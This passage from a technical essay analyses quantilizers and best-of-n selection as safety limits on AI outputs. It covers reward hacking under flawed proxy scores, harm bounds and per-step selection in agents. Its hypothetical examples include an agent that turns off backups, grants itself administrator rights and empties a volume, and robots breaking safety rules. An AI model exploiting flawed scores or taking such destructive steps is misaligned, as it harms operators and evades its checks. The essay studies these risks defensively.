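Some people expect p/s to be large for the most ambitious tasks. Kwa (2024), in *The murderous shortcut*, considers an AI that has to meet a specification, such as curing cancer, when most plans that meet it are unsafe. A quantilizer is not enough in that case, where p is at least half of s. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* calls this claim about hard goals "success-conditioned convergence". The more familiar idea of instrumental convergence is that most goals an AI might have would favor similar actions, such as seeking power.

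"Most plans" has a definite meaning only relative to a distribution over plans. Most conceivable ways to cure cancer might be monstrous, but most of the successful ones a medical researcher would write down are clinical programs. A base distribution that imitates researchers weights plans by how likely researchers are to write them, so p/s could be small even if the claim is true of all conceivable plans. This reply gets weaker as s falls, because the successful samples then come from a part of the distribution that nobody knows much about. If power and danger rise together, as Jermyn believes, p/s should grow as s falls.

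### The best q for a given amount of harm

For graded scores, we can calculate how selective to be. Suppose that the proxy score is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and that an output's true value is its score minus its harm. Let k be the expected harm of a single draw, in the same units as the score. The top fraction q of the distribution has an average score of 1 − q/2, and by Taylor's bound its expected harm is at most k/q. A q-quantilizer therefore guarantees an expected value of at least

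1 − q/2 − k/q.

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives −1/2 + k/q² = 0, so the best choice is

q = √(2k),

and the guaranteed value is then 1 − √(2k). If k is one half or more, the best q is 1, which means taking a single draw without any selection.

Suppose the best script is worth 10 dollars more than the worst. One unit of score is then worth 10 dollars, and k is the loss from a destroyed database, in units of 10 dollars, divided by 100,000.

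| Loss if a script destroys the data | k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| $5,000 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| $50,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| $500,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Reducing the loss from 5,000 dollars to 50, for example with better backups, cuts k a hundredfold but lowers the best q only tenfold, which justifies about ten times as many draws. At a loss of a million dollars, the guarantee is negative even for a single draw, so the company should not run unread scripts at all.

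Best-of-n has an average score of n/(n + 1) and a ceiling of n·k, so the best n is 1/√k − 1, which again depends on the square root of k. For k = 0.005, that is 13 draws, with a guaranteed value of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for the exact quantilizer.

The calculation tolerates fairly large errors in k. A q-quantilizer has a better guarantee than a single draw as long as k is below q/2, so a company that chose q = 0.01 because it estimated k at 0.00005 could have underestimated k by a factor of 100 before a single draw would have been as good. That margin is comfortable by most standards, but rewording a single request changed the rate of harm more than 2,000-fold in the tests by Angell and colleagues.

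The square-root rule also depends on the score having a maximum. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the top fraction q has an average of 1 + log(1/q), and the best q is k. A hundredfold reduction in harm then justifies a hundred times as many draws, because more draws keep producing much better scores. The calculation assumes that the score is right about everything except harm, so it doesn't test whether the outputs are also much better.

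### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

A skeptic can argue that quantilizing is only a version of an old safety measure, which is to limit how much a powerful AI can output. Suppose a perfect optimizer can send only b bits to the outside world, and it uses them to send the number of the best strategy in a numbered list of 2^b random ones. That strategy will typically be in about the top 2^(−b) of all strategies, so the optimizer does roughly as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^(−b).

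The argument also works in the other direction. If a strategy takes b bits to describe, it makes up about 2^(−b) of random strategies, so a quantilizer with q set to about that fraction performs as well as the best b-bit strategy. So the two designs are equivalent up to a few bits. The skeptic concludes that if a short output doesn't make a powerful optimizer safe, quantilizing doesn't either.

For best-of-n sampling, the equivalence is clearly right. Once the model has written 100 drafts, the selector contributes only a number from 1 to 100, or about 6.6 bits. But the danger also depends on what the selector is choosing from, which the argument doesn't account for. Suppose the drafts were random strings of tokens. A command that deletes everything can be a few tokens long, while a careful cleanup script takes dozens, so destructive scripts would far outnumber good ones. With p larger than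 s, the guarantee would be worthless. A language model makes good scripts common and destructive ones rare, so the same 6.6 bits of selection are much less dangerous.

Bits also make the p/s criterion easy to read. An outcome with a base probability of one in 100,000 takes 16.6 bits of selection to make likely, and a success with a base probability of one in 100 takes 6.6. The 10-bit difference is the margin of safety, and 2^(−10) is about one in 1,000, which is the ceiling calculated above. The skeptic is right that quantilizing cannot make strong selection safe, because around 100,000 draws would use up all 16.6 bits.

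### When more samples make the answers worse

Besides the risk of severe harm, another reason to stop drawing samples is that the quality of the chosen output can decline. Most research on this question starts from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They trained proxy reward models on the preferences of a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. As selection by the proxy got stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell. Researchers call the decline overoptimization or reward hacking.

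Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far best-of-n can fall short. They compare its expected true quality with that of some better policy that the developer would like to match. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's outputs. Let C be the better policy's coverage coefficient, the average factor by which it raises the base probability of its own outputs. If scores run from 0 to 1 and N is large enough compared with C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

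C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The coverage term, C · log(1/ε)/N, shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain something as good as the better policy's outputs. If that policy is the base model restricted to correct answers, each correct answer becomes 1/s times as likely, so C is 1/s and about 1/s draws are again needed.

The error term, √(N·ε²), grows with N, and it follows from the density ratio bound. Treat the squared error of the reward model as the harm in Taylor's argument. Selection can multiply its average by at most N. Since the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares,

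(average error after selection)² ≤ average squared error after selection ≤ N·ε².

Taking the square root gives the error term. By the same argument, the error on the better policy's outputs is at most √(C·ε²), which is smaller because C is less than N.

The actual error can be comparable in size to the error term. Suppose the reward model overrates one output in 100 by half a point and scores the rest correctly, so that ε is 0.05. If the overrated outputs get the highest scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, for an average error of 0.32. The error term limits this average to √(100 · 0.05²), or 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove that for any given N, the true shortfall is in some cases as large as the error term, up to logarithmic factors.

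Choosing N to balance the two terms leaves a shortfall that scales as ε^(2/3), and best-of-n provably can do no better in general. The smallest shortfall any method can theoretically achieve scales as ε. If ε is 0.001, then ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the optimum. The best N grows only as the cube root of 1/ε², so if the mean squared error ε² falls by a factor of 1,000, the best N rises about tenfold.

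Best-of-n does much better when answers are either right or wrong. With N somewhat above 1/s, the shortfall is at most about √(ε²/s), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound is nearly optimal and has the same form as the p/s criterion, but with squared error in place of harm and a square root over the ratio.

### A method that does not get worse with more samples

Like picking at random from the top k candidates, an algorithm that Huang and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism separates the number of draws from the limit on how far the result can depart from the base model. It aims for the distribution that gives each output y the probability

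P(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where r(y) is the proxy score, β is a setting that the developer chooses, and λ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs below the threshold get no probability, and above it the multiplier rises in proportion to the score. Under a quantilizer the multiplier would be flat, and under a KL penalty it would rise exponentially.

The algorithm draws N outputs and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. A larger N only brings the result closer to the target distribution, so for any fixed β, the guarantee holds at every sufficiently large N. Quality can still fall somewhat as N grows if it started out above the guaranteed level. With the best β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which is the optimum.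 But finding that β requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

The target distribution also satisfies Taylor's guarantee, although the paper does not discuss rare harms. The threshold λ is at least the base model's average score minus β, so if scores lie between 0 and 1, no multiplier exceeds 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.01, expected harm is at most 101 times the base model's, whether the developer draws 1,000 samples or a million.

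Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with several small language models and four reward models. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and compared the methods at N = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample for the smallest reward model, OASST, and the largest, ArmoRM.

| Base model | OASST: best-of-n | OASST: pessimistic | ArmoRM: best-of-n | ArmoRM: pessimistic |
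|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

Choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random when the reward model was weak. With the strong reward model, best-of-n was more accurate than the pessimistic method for every base model, and by a wide margin for Mistral-7B. This comparison slightly favors the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best β but fixed n at 8,192. They report that the two methods perform similarly when n is also well chosen, as their theory predicts for right-or-wrong answers.

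In the one problem examined closely, ArmoRM succeeded because its highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. The top-scoring answer in a large enough sample is therefore always right. Whether drawing more samples leads to overoptimization depends on the particular score and task.

### Finding the turning point

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to predict when quality will start to fall. They describe true quality as a function of an output's percentile u in the proxy ranking. This function determines the expected quality for every n, because best-of-n multiplies the probability at percentile u by n·u^(n−1).

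Suppose that quality equals u up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it, because the top 5% of scores all come from exploiting the reward model. The expected quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1). It rises from 0.45 for a single draw to 0.62 for four draws, then falls below the single-draw value at 14 draws and is below 0.01 by 100 draws.

The abstract calls this rise and fall "inevitable", but the theorem behind it shows only that expected quality changes direction at most once as n grows. That allows four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and steady decline. Only the second is reward hacking in the usual sense, and it occurs only if quality falls toward the very top of the ranking.

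Even the claim of a single turning point is too strong, because quality can rise, fall and rise again as n grows. Suppose outputs are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the ranking and above the 99.9th, and worthless everywhere else. The winner is good 40% of the time with a single draw, 61% with best-of-3, 5% with best-of-45 and 63% with best-of-1,000. The proof mistakenly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. Its conclusion holds if quality has a single peak along the ranking, which is probably the usual case. But a company that stopped testing at 50 draws could miss a second rise.

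Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the best setting. It takes outputs with both proxy and true scores, estimates how quality varies with the percentile, and finds the n at which expected quality stops rising. It can also tune the temperature of soft best-of-n, or the average number of draws in a new method, Best-of-Poisson. Best-of-Poisson draws one sample plus a random number of additional samples, μ on average, and keeps the best. Its density ratio is at most μ + 1, the average number of draws, so Taylor's argument covers it too.

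One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy that was wrong only about the top few percent. When it was wrong about the top 5%, soft best-of-n at a tuned temperature earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, from around 50 samples on. A more realistic experiment used small proxy reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the pairs mislabeled in some runs. Where quality rose and then fell, the tuned methods stopped at the peak. Some proxies were so bad that the best setting was not to select at all.

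HedgeTune needs true scores, at least for a one-time calibration. A developer can get them from a slower, better judge, as long as the calibration outputs resemble those in later use.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If overoptimization happens because a reward model is unreliable on unusual outputs, another remedy is to lower those outputs' scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call their version "caution". They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar the answer is. The selector subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy score and picks the answer with the highest result.

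They criticize the method of Huang and colleagues as too conservative, because it discourages all unusual outputs, including unusually good ones. Block worked on both papers. In the new tests, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and OASST again supplied the proxy score. The network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

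| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, although their figures show a small drop at the end. On the two harder sets, the reward model hurt more than it helped, and selecting by familiarity alone worked best. On BigBench-Hard, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was right less than 2% of the time.

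In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, orderly solution that gave the wrong number and ignored the required format. Caution moved it down to 996th place. The method may have worked partly because it ranks answers in the usual format higher, and those answers also tend to be correct on these tests.

Caution changes how the draws are ranked, but the output is still one of the n draws, so the ceiling on harm is still n times the base rate. Whether actual harm falls depends on whether harmful outputs look unfamiliar, and a script that empties the archive with ordinary commands may look typical.

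### Quantilizers against imitators and optimizers

The studies above change how best-of-n selects or how much it selects. Carey tested quantilizers directly against both imitation and optimization, in three simple simulated environments. In each one, the agent received a flawed score and a set of human demonstrations:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to build up momentum between two hills to reach a finish line. The proxy score rewarded being far to the right, so the optimizer parked on the right-hand hill.
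- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely, which the designer was assumed not to want.

The quantilizers learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They achieved better true performance than the optimizers in all three environments, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation of all the demonstrations in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while larger values of q brought no substantial improvement. Forward lean correlated with good performance among the human players in Hopper, so the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores were in fact better.

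The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous. The paper is also inconsistent about which values of q were tested. The methods section gives values from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. This matters because the one clear success was at 0.01, which is outside the range in the methods section.

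Small values of q also leave few demonstrations to learn from. There were 380 demonstrations of Video Pinball, so the top 1% is about four games. A network trained on four games may do things that none of the players did, and then the density ratio bound no longer holds. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it returns one of the model's own outputs without training on the top ones.

### Wrong answers and destroyed databases

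All of these experiments measure lost quality. A wrong answer to a math problem scores zero, the lowest possible score. The base models in these tests also give wrong answers often, so a few hundred questions are enough to reveal a decline from 79% to 71%. Severe harm, by contrast, can far outweigh the benefit of a good output and may be too rare to appear in any test of ordinary size.

Tuning n for quality can therefore completely miss the risk of a destructive script. Suppose the company calibrates HedgeTune with 10,000 thoroughly tested scripts. If one script in 100,000 is destructive, the calibration set has a 90% chance of containing none. If quality peaks at 200 draws, the company will choose n = 200, and the chance that the selected script is destructive may rise to one in 500.

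Huang and colleagues' error term, √(N·ε²), is a poor guide here too. Suppose that a destructive script does 100,000 units of harm, where one unit is the value of a good script, and that a single draw does one unit of harm on average. Suppose also that the reward model's only error is to leave out this harm. By Taylor's bound, best-of-100 does at most 100 units of harm on average, but √(N·ε²) is about 3,200. Squaring the error makes rare, very large losses dominate the estimate, so Taylor's bound, which multiplies the expected harm of one draw by N, is tighter for such losses.

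A company that cares about both quality and harm should draw the number of samples at which quality peaks, which it can find by experiment, but no more than the highest rate of harm it will accept divided by the base rate. If it accepts one destroyed database in 10,000 runs and the base rate is one in 100,000, the limit is ten samples, even if quality keeps improving up to 500.

If the company can recognize the harm with a slow test, it can also test the winning scripts directly. If about 3,000 of them caused no loss, the company could be 95% confident that at most one in 1,000 is destructive. To establish the same limit for best-of-100 through Taylor's bound, it would have to test 300,000 single drafts. But the direct result holds only for the score and the n that the company used, while the bound covers any way of choosing among 100 drafts.

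## Selecting repeatedly and selecting at every step

A bound that holds for any way of choosing among 100 drafts covers only one choice, but the company needs new scripts every day. It may also replace the script writer with an agent, which issues one command, sees the result and then decides on the next. How the choices affect one another determines whether the limit on harm stays at n times the base level or grows far beyond it.

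### Many unrelated requests

Suppose the company maintains 10,000 separate servers and runs one script on each of them every year, picking each script from n drafts. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the expected harm of a single draw for each request. Expected values add up, so

expected total harm ≤ n·h₁ + n·h₂ + … = n × (expected total harm of single draws).

The factor remains n regardless of the number of requests, but the total expected harm grows with each request. If one draft in 100,000 is destructive and a company makes 10,000 requests a year, single draws would destroy an average of one database every ten years, and best-of-100 could destroy ten a year. A company that accepts at most one loss a year can therefore draw at most ten samples per request. The same limit holds for harms that can happen only once, such as bankruptcy, because adding up the risks of each request then overstates the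 overall risk.

This calculation holds only if the requests are unrelated. If all the scripts run on the same server, yesterday's script can change what today's script does, so the company is making a series of connected choices.

### Choosing at every step

An agent can apply best-of-n to each command by drawing n candidates, running the one with the highest score and continuing from the result. A text generator can do the same with blocks of text. The base probability of a complete text y with T blocks is a product:

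P(y) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(y_T | y₁, …, y_(T−1)).

Selection can raise each factor at most n-fold, so it can raise the product at most n^T-fold:

probability of y under per-step selection ≤ n^T · P(y).

Keeping the best of four samples at each of ten blocks gives a bound of 4^10, or about a million. Drawing four complete texts and keeping the best uses the same number of tokens but gives a bound of 4.

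To see the benefit of accepting the higher bound, suppose that each of a text's ten blocks has an independent score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the text's total score is the sum of its block scores.

| Method | Ratio bound | Average total score | Cost in complete texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single text | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Best of 4 complete texts | 4 | 5.9 | 4 |
| Best of 4 at each block | 1,048,576 | 8.0 | 4 |
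| Quantilizer over complete texts, q = 1/1,400 | 1,400 | 8.0 | 1,400 |

Per-step selection reaches a score of 8.0 with the computation needed to generate four texts, while a quantilizer that ranks complete texts needs about 1,400. But the quantilizer's bound is 750 times lower for the same score. Computation also limits how strongly a developer can select among complete texts, since reaching a ratio of a million requires generating about a million texts, and per-step selection removes that limit.

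According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A plan made of 100 actions from the 99th percentile is far more extreme than a 99th-percentile plan. If the scores of 100 actions are independent and uniform, plans in the top 1% by total score have actions that average only about the 58th percentile, because high and low scores mostly cancel out. Choosing every action from the top 1% instead produces plans whose actions average the 99.5th percentile, and such a plan can be up to 100^100, or 10^200, times as likely as under the base distribution. Almost nobody whose behavior shaped that distribution would produce such a plan. Someone hoping for a cure for cancer may want one, but Taylor's theorem then offers no useful protection.

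n^T overstates the danger for predictable text. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.9, selection can make that word at most 1.11 times as likely, whatever n is.

### Chains of rare choices

How close the harm comes to the bound depends on how many rare choices it requires. Suppose one bad command is enough, and the base model issues it with a small probability p at each of ten steps. The chance of harm is then about 10p without selection and at most 10·n·p with it, so selection multiplies the chance by at most about n, the same factor as for unrelated requests.

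Some harms require several unusual choices in a row. An agent trying to free disk space might turn off the nightly backup, delete the old snapshots, switch off the confirmation prompt, give itself administrator rights and then empty the main volume. If the base model takes each step with probability 0.01 given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion. When the score favors every step, best-of-n takes each with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

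| Selection | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| Best of 10 complete sessions | 1 in a billion |
| Best of 10 at each step | 8 in a million |
| Best of 100 at each step | 10% |

The last two rows assume that every step scores well. If only the final step does, and the score neither favors nor penalizes the others, best-of-10 at each step completes the chain about once in a billion sessions, no more often than choosing among ten complete sessions. The dangerous scores are those that reward partial progress toward something harmful. Freed disk space is one of them, because deleting snapshots also frees space.

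### When harm grows only linearly

Per-step selection allows a useful bound on harm if total harm is the sum of the harm at each step and the base model is safe after every history. A history is everything that has happened in the session so far.

Let b(h) be the base model's expected harm at the next step after history h. Selecting among n candidates for that step raises it to at most n·b(h). If b(h) is at most ε for every history, each of the T steps contributes at most n·ε, and

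expected total harm ≤ n · T · ε.

With n = 10, T = 50 and ε = one in a million, the limit is one in 2,000. Without the second condition, the bound would be 10^50 times the base harm.

A low average rate of harm does not satisfy the second condition, because selection also changes which histories occur. Suppose the base model switches off confirmation prompts in one session out of 1,000, empties the archive in 1% of those sessions, and never empties it otherwise. Its average rate of harm is one in 100,000. If the score favors both steps, best-of-100 at each step switches off the prompts in 9.5% of sessions and empties the archive in 63% of those, or 6% of all sessions. Choosing the best of 100 complete sessions would empty the archive at most once in 1,000 selections.

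Language models do perform much worse after some histories. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), researchers trained a model and collected partial texts after which it had made a mistake. When the model continued from these again, it produced a correct text only 33% of the time. Deleting the last token first raised this to 37%, and deleting the last eight raised it to 79%. The researchers chose these partial texts because the model had failed there, so the percentages don't measure how common such histories are. But they show that the trouble can start several tokens before the visible mistake.

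A company can check the second condition by running the agent with selection switched on, stopping it at random moments, and measuring how often a single command sampled from the base model without selection would do harm. If this rate averages ε over the histories that selection produces, the n·T·ε bound holds, even if the rate is higher after some histories. The result applies only to the score and the n used in the test, because changing either would lead the agent into different histories.

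The first condition fails when harm lies in a pattern of choices that are harmless one by one. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with even odds under the base distribution, while another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. Selection can make each choice at most twice as likely, but it can make a particular sequence, which might be dangerous software, up to 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Selecting trades for profit does not tend to produce such software. The example shows only that a small factor at every step does not guarantee a safe sequence unless we know that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice.

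### Retrying until a test passes

Many agents write some code, run the tests and try again until the tests pass, instead of drawing a fixed number of candidates. For a single output, this is the rewind-and-repeat procedure, whose ratio bound is one over the pass rate, regardless of how many attempts the developer planned.

The limit is easy to extend to other ways of stopping. Wald's identity, a standard result in probability, applies when the decision to stop depends only on the draws so far. The expected harm of all the drafts together is then the average number of draws times the harm of a single draw. The draft that the agent keeps cannot do more harm than all of them combined, so

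expected harm ≤ (average number of draws) × (expected harm of a single draw).

This also covers an employee who keeps pressing "regenerate" until the answer looks right. If the tests run on a live server, the rejected drafts also cause harm, and the expected total harm equals the limit.

Retrying at every step multiplies the effects of the individual steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one half of the candidates pass, whatever happened before. The agent needs 20 candidates on average, as much text as two complete attempts, but each complete text that passes every test becomes 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as it was without selection. An engineer who looks only at computing use would see it double and could miss this much larger increase. Generating complete texts and discarding every one that fails any test would give exactly the same distribution, but it would take 1,024 attempts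 on average.

### Blockwise best-of-n

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes per-step selection for text. The base model writes K short continuations, each M tokens long. A second model, the prefix scorer, estimates from the unfinished text how good the finished response will be. The system keeps the highest-scoring continuation and repeats the procedure from there. This takes about as much computation as best-of-K on complete responses, but the user sees the first words after M tokens instead of waiting for K full responses.

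In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens also earned a higher worst-case reward, a measure that combines several objectives, than choosing among 16 complete responses. The test used 1,024 prompts and responses of up to 256 tokens. A full-length response has 16 blocks of 16 tokens, so choosing at every block raises the ratio bound from 16 to 4^16, or about 4 billion, while generating a quarter as much text.

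Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of blockwise best-of-n is at most

(expected number of blocks) × (log n − (n − 1)/n).

They explain that blockwise selection in effect scores a number of complete responses that grows exponentially with the number of blocks, while KL grows only linearly. For best-of-4, the limit is 0.64 nats per block, so 16 blocks can add up to 10.2 nats. The same formula gives that limit for choosing the best of more than 60,000 complete responses. Averaged over the tokens, 10.2 nats is only 0.04 nats per token, which is why Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total.

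The theorem holds for any prefix scorer because it bounds only how far selection can move the text from the base distribution. As with a single choice, a KL bound is weak protection against rare harms. Shorter blocks raise the bound further. If the system chose among four options at each of 256 tokens, the bound would be 163 nats. The true divergence would probably be much smaller, since one token often already has most of the probability and selection can add little to it.

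### Steering a robot with a flawed verifier

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how repeated selection affects safety in simulated robots. They used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and tested it on 60 household tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a nearby human hand.

The title refers to best-of-N, but the method selects repeatedly during an episode. The model proposes N short movements, a verifier predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the best-scoring one for five control steps before choosing again. An episode lasts up to 200 control steps, which allows up to 40 selections. With N = 75, the ratio bound for a full-length episode is 75^40, or about 10^75. Taylor's theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee, and any evidence about safety has to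 come from the measurements.

The verifier scored each movement on progress and predicted rule violations, weighted equally. In one condition, its predictions were perfect. In three others, either the predicted positions of objects had random errors of about 10 cm, or the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly.

| | No selection | N = 75, perfect verifier | N = 75, flawed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
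| Task completed with no violation | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Episodes with a violation | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

On average, the flawed verifiers made the robot slightly safer than no selection, although they lost most of the reduction in violations that a perfect verifier achieves. In some cases, however, adding candidates made the robot much less safe. On the hardest tasks near people, when the verifier's simulation made the arm respond too strongly, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. In a task where the robot had to put down a banana, going from 5 candidates to 50 raised violations from 40% to 80%. The researchers chose these cases after seeing the results, and the banana figures come from only ten episodes each, so they show that adding candidates can reduce safety but not how often it does.

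Khattar and colleagues distinguish violations that the verifier predicted but a high progress score outweighed from violations that it failed to predict. To count the second kind, they went back to saved situations and applied a stricter method that discards every candidate with a predicted violation, then chooses the one with the most progress. With noisy positions, this method chose a movement that broke a safety rule 95 times at N = 5 and 161 times at N = 75. A larger set of candidates contains more movements that make good progress by breaking a rule in a way the verifier does not predict, and no filter based on the verifier's predictions can remove them.

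The number of such choices rose by a factor of 1.7 while N rose by a factor of 15, so harm grew far more slowly than in the worst case. This is reassuring about ordinary accidents but provides little evidence about rare disasters, because violations were already common, occurring in a tenth of the episodes even without selection.

Soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favors high scores, helped somewhat. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best setting lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2% and raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. The gain was smaller with noisy positions. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

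The researchers also tried to rebalance the safety and progress scores by fitting their weights to accurate outcomes. This worked well on the hardest tasks near people, but with an arm that responded too weakly, it raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, apparently because the verifier's predictions of violations were so unreliable that ignoring them gave the best result on the measure used for fitting.

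### Errors of step-by-step verifiers

Choosing one step at a time does not have to weaken the guarantee. Let v(x) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the partial text x, ends up with one of the top 1% of complete texts. Suppose a system multiplies the base probability of each possible next token by

v(text including the token) / v(text before it).

When we multiply these factors over a complete text, the intermediate values cancel, leaving v at the end divided by v at the start. This ratio is 1/0.01, or 100, for texts in the top 1% and zero for all others. The system is therefore a 0.01-quantilizer over complete texts, even though it writes one token at a time and never discards a draft.

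Nobody has exact values of v, and errors in the estimates don't cancel. If each estimate can be up to 10% too high or too low, the factor at one step can be inflated by a multiple of 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. Over 50 steps, these errors can multiply to about 23,000, raising the bound from 100 to 2.3 million. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls this error amplification and finds that seemingly benign errors in a process verifier (a model that judges unfinished text, like the prefix scorer) can cause catastrophic failures.

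That paper's remedy is VGB, a method that can delete its latest text as well as add to it. VGB moves at random through the tree of partial texts, guided by the verifier and the base model. It generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for approximate counting. In their walk, errors in the intermediate estimates make the walk take longer to settle but don't change the long-run probability of a complete object. VGB is provably more robust to verifier errors than standard methods. But if the final score favors a rare harm, even a perfect walk would only bring the result back to the sequence-level bound.

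*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out that keeping only the top candidate among many partial solutions favors the one whose score the verifier overestimates most. A single overrated candidate can displace all the good ones, and the risk accumulates with every step. If this happened at 5% of steps, only 36% of solutions would get through 20 steps without it happening.

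Keeping several candidates lowers the risk that one overrated candidate will push out all the others. *Step-level beam search*, as *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines it, maintains K partial solutions. At each step it keeps the best b and draws K/b continuations of each, so it takes b overrated candidates to push out everything else. The 2026 paper proves that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

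The counting argument for best-of-n gives a ratio bound for beam search as well. The expected number of copies of a given first step among the K candidates is K times its base probability. After that, each surviving copy gets K/b continuations, so over T steps the probability of returning a text y is at most

K · (K/b)^(T−1) · P(y).

For K = 16 and ten steps, the bound depends heavily on how many candidates survive:

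| Candidates kept at each step | Ratio bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| 4 | 4.2 million |
| 8 | 8,192 |
| 16 | 16 |

The last row is equivalent to drawing 16 complete texts and choosing once at the end. All four versions generate about the same amount of text, so a developer can get a much better guarantee by pruning less often or less severely, but the score will be lower.

### Ranking complete courses of action

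The simplest way to restore Taylor's bound is to rank complete courses of action. Carey does this by treating the agent's whole policy as a single action and scoring it by the total reward over an episode. In Video Pinball, for example, each selection covers an entire game. A quantilizer that selects this way has a ratio of at most 1/q, regardless of the number of steps in an episode.

An agent that works on a server could similarly complete 100 sessions in sandboxes, and the company could then replay the best one on the real server. The bound of 100 then holds for any harm that the recorded commands do. But the real server may react differently from the sandbox, and if the agent has to improvise, it makes new choices that the ranking did not cover. Trying all 100 sessions on real servers would avoid that problem, but it would also do the harm of all 100.

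### Sharing one budget across the steps

If the agent has to choose as it goes, the company can limit the product of the factors. Let n_t be the largest factor by which selection can raise the probability of any candidate at step t. The ratio for the whole session is at most

n₁ · n₂ · … · n_T,

so keeping this product at or below 100 gives the same guarantee as best-of-100 on complete sessions. The agent does not have to plan its spending in advance. It can keep a running product, and once it has used up the budget, take single draws for the rest of the session.

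If a total factor of 100 is split equally across ten steps, each step gets a factor of 100^(1/10), or about 1.58. Drawing 19 candidates at each step and picking one at random from the best 12 comes close to this, with a total ratio of 99. In the example with ten uniform scores, this method gives an average total of 6.75, compared with 7.4 for a 0.01-quantilizer over complete texts.

If a bound of 100 is split evenly over 1,000 steps, the factor per step is 1.005, which allows almost no selection. The average total score rises by only about 2 points from 500, whereas ranking complete courses of action with the same bound would raise it by 24. An agent with a long task would do better to select only at the few decisions where selection matters most, such as which general approach to take. It could use best-of-10 for two of these decisions and stay within the bound.

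### Choosing a state and staying there

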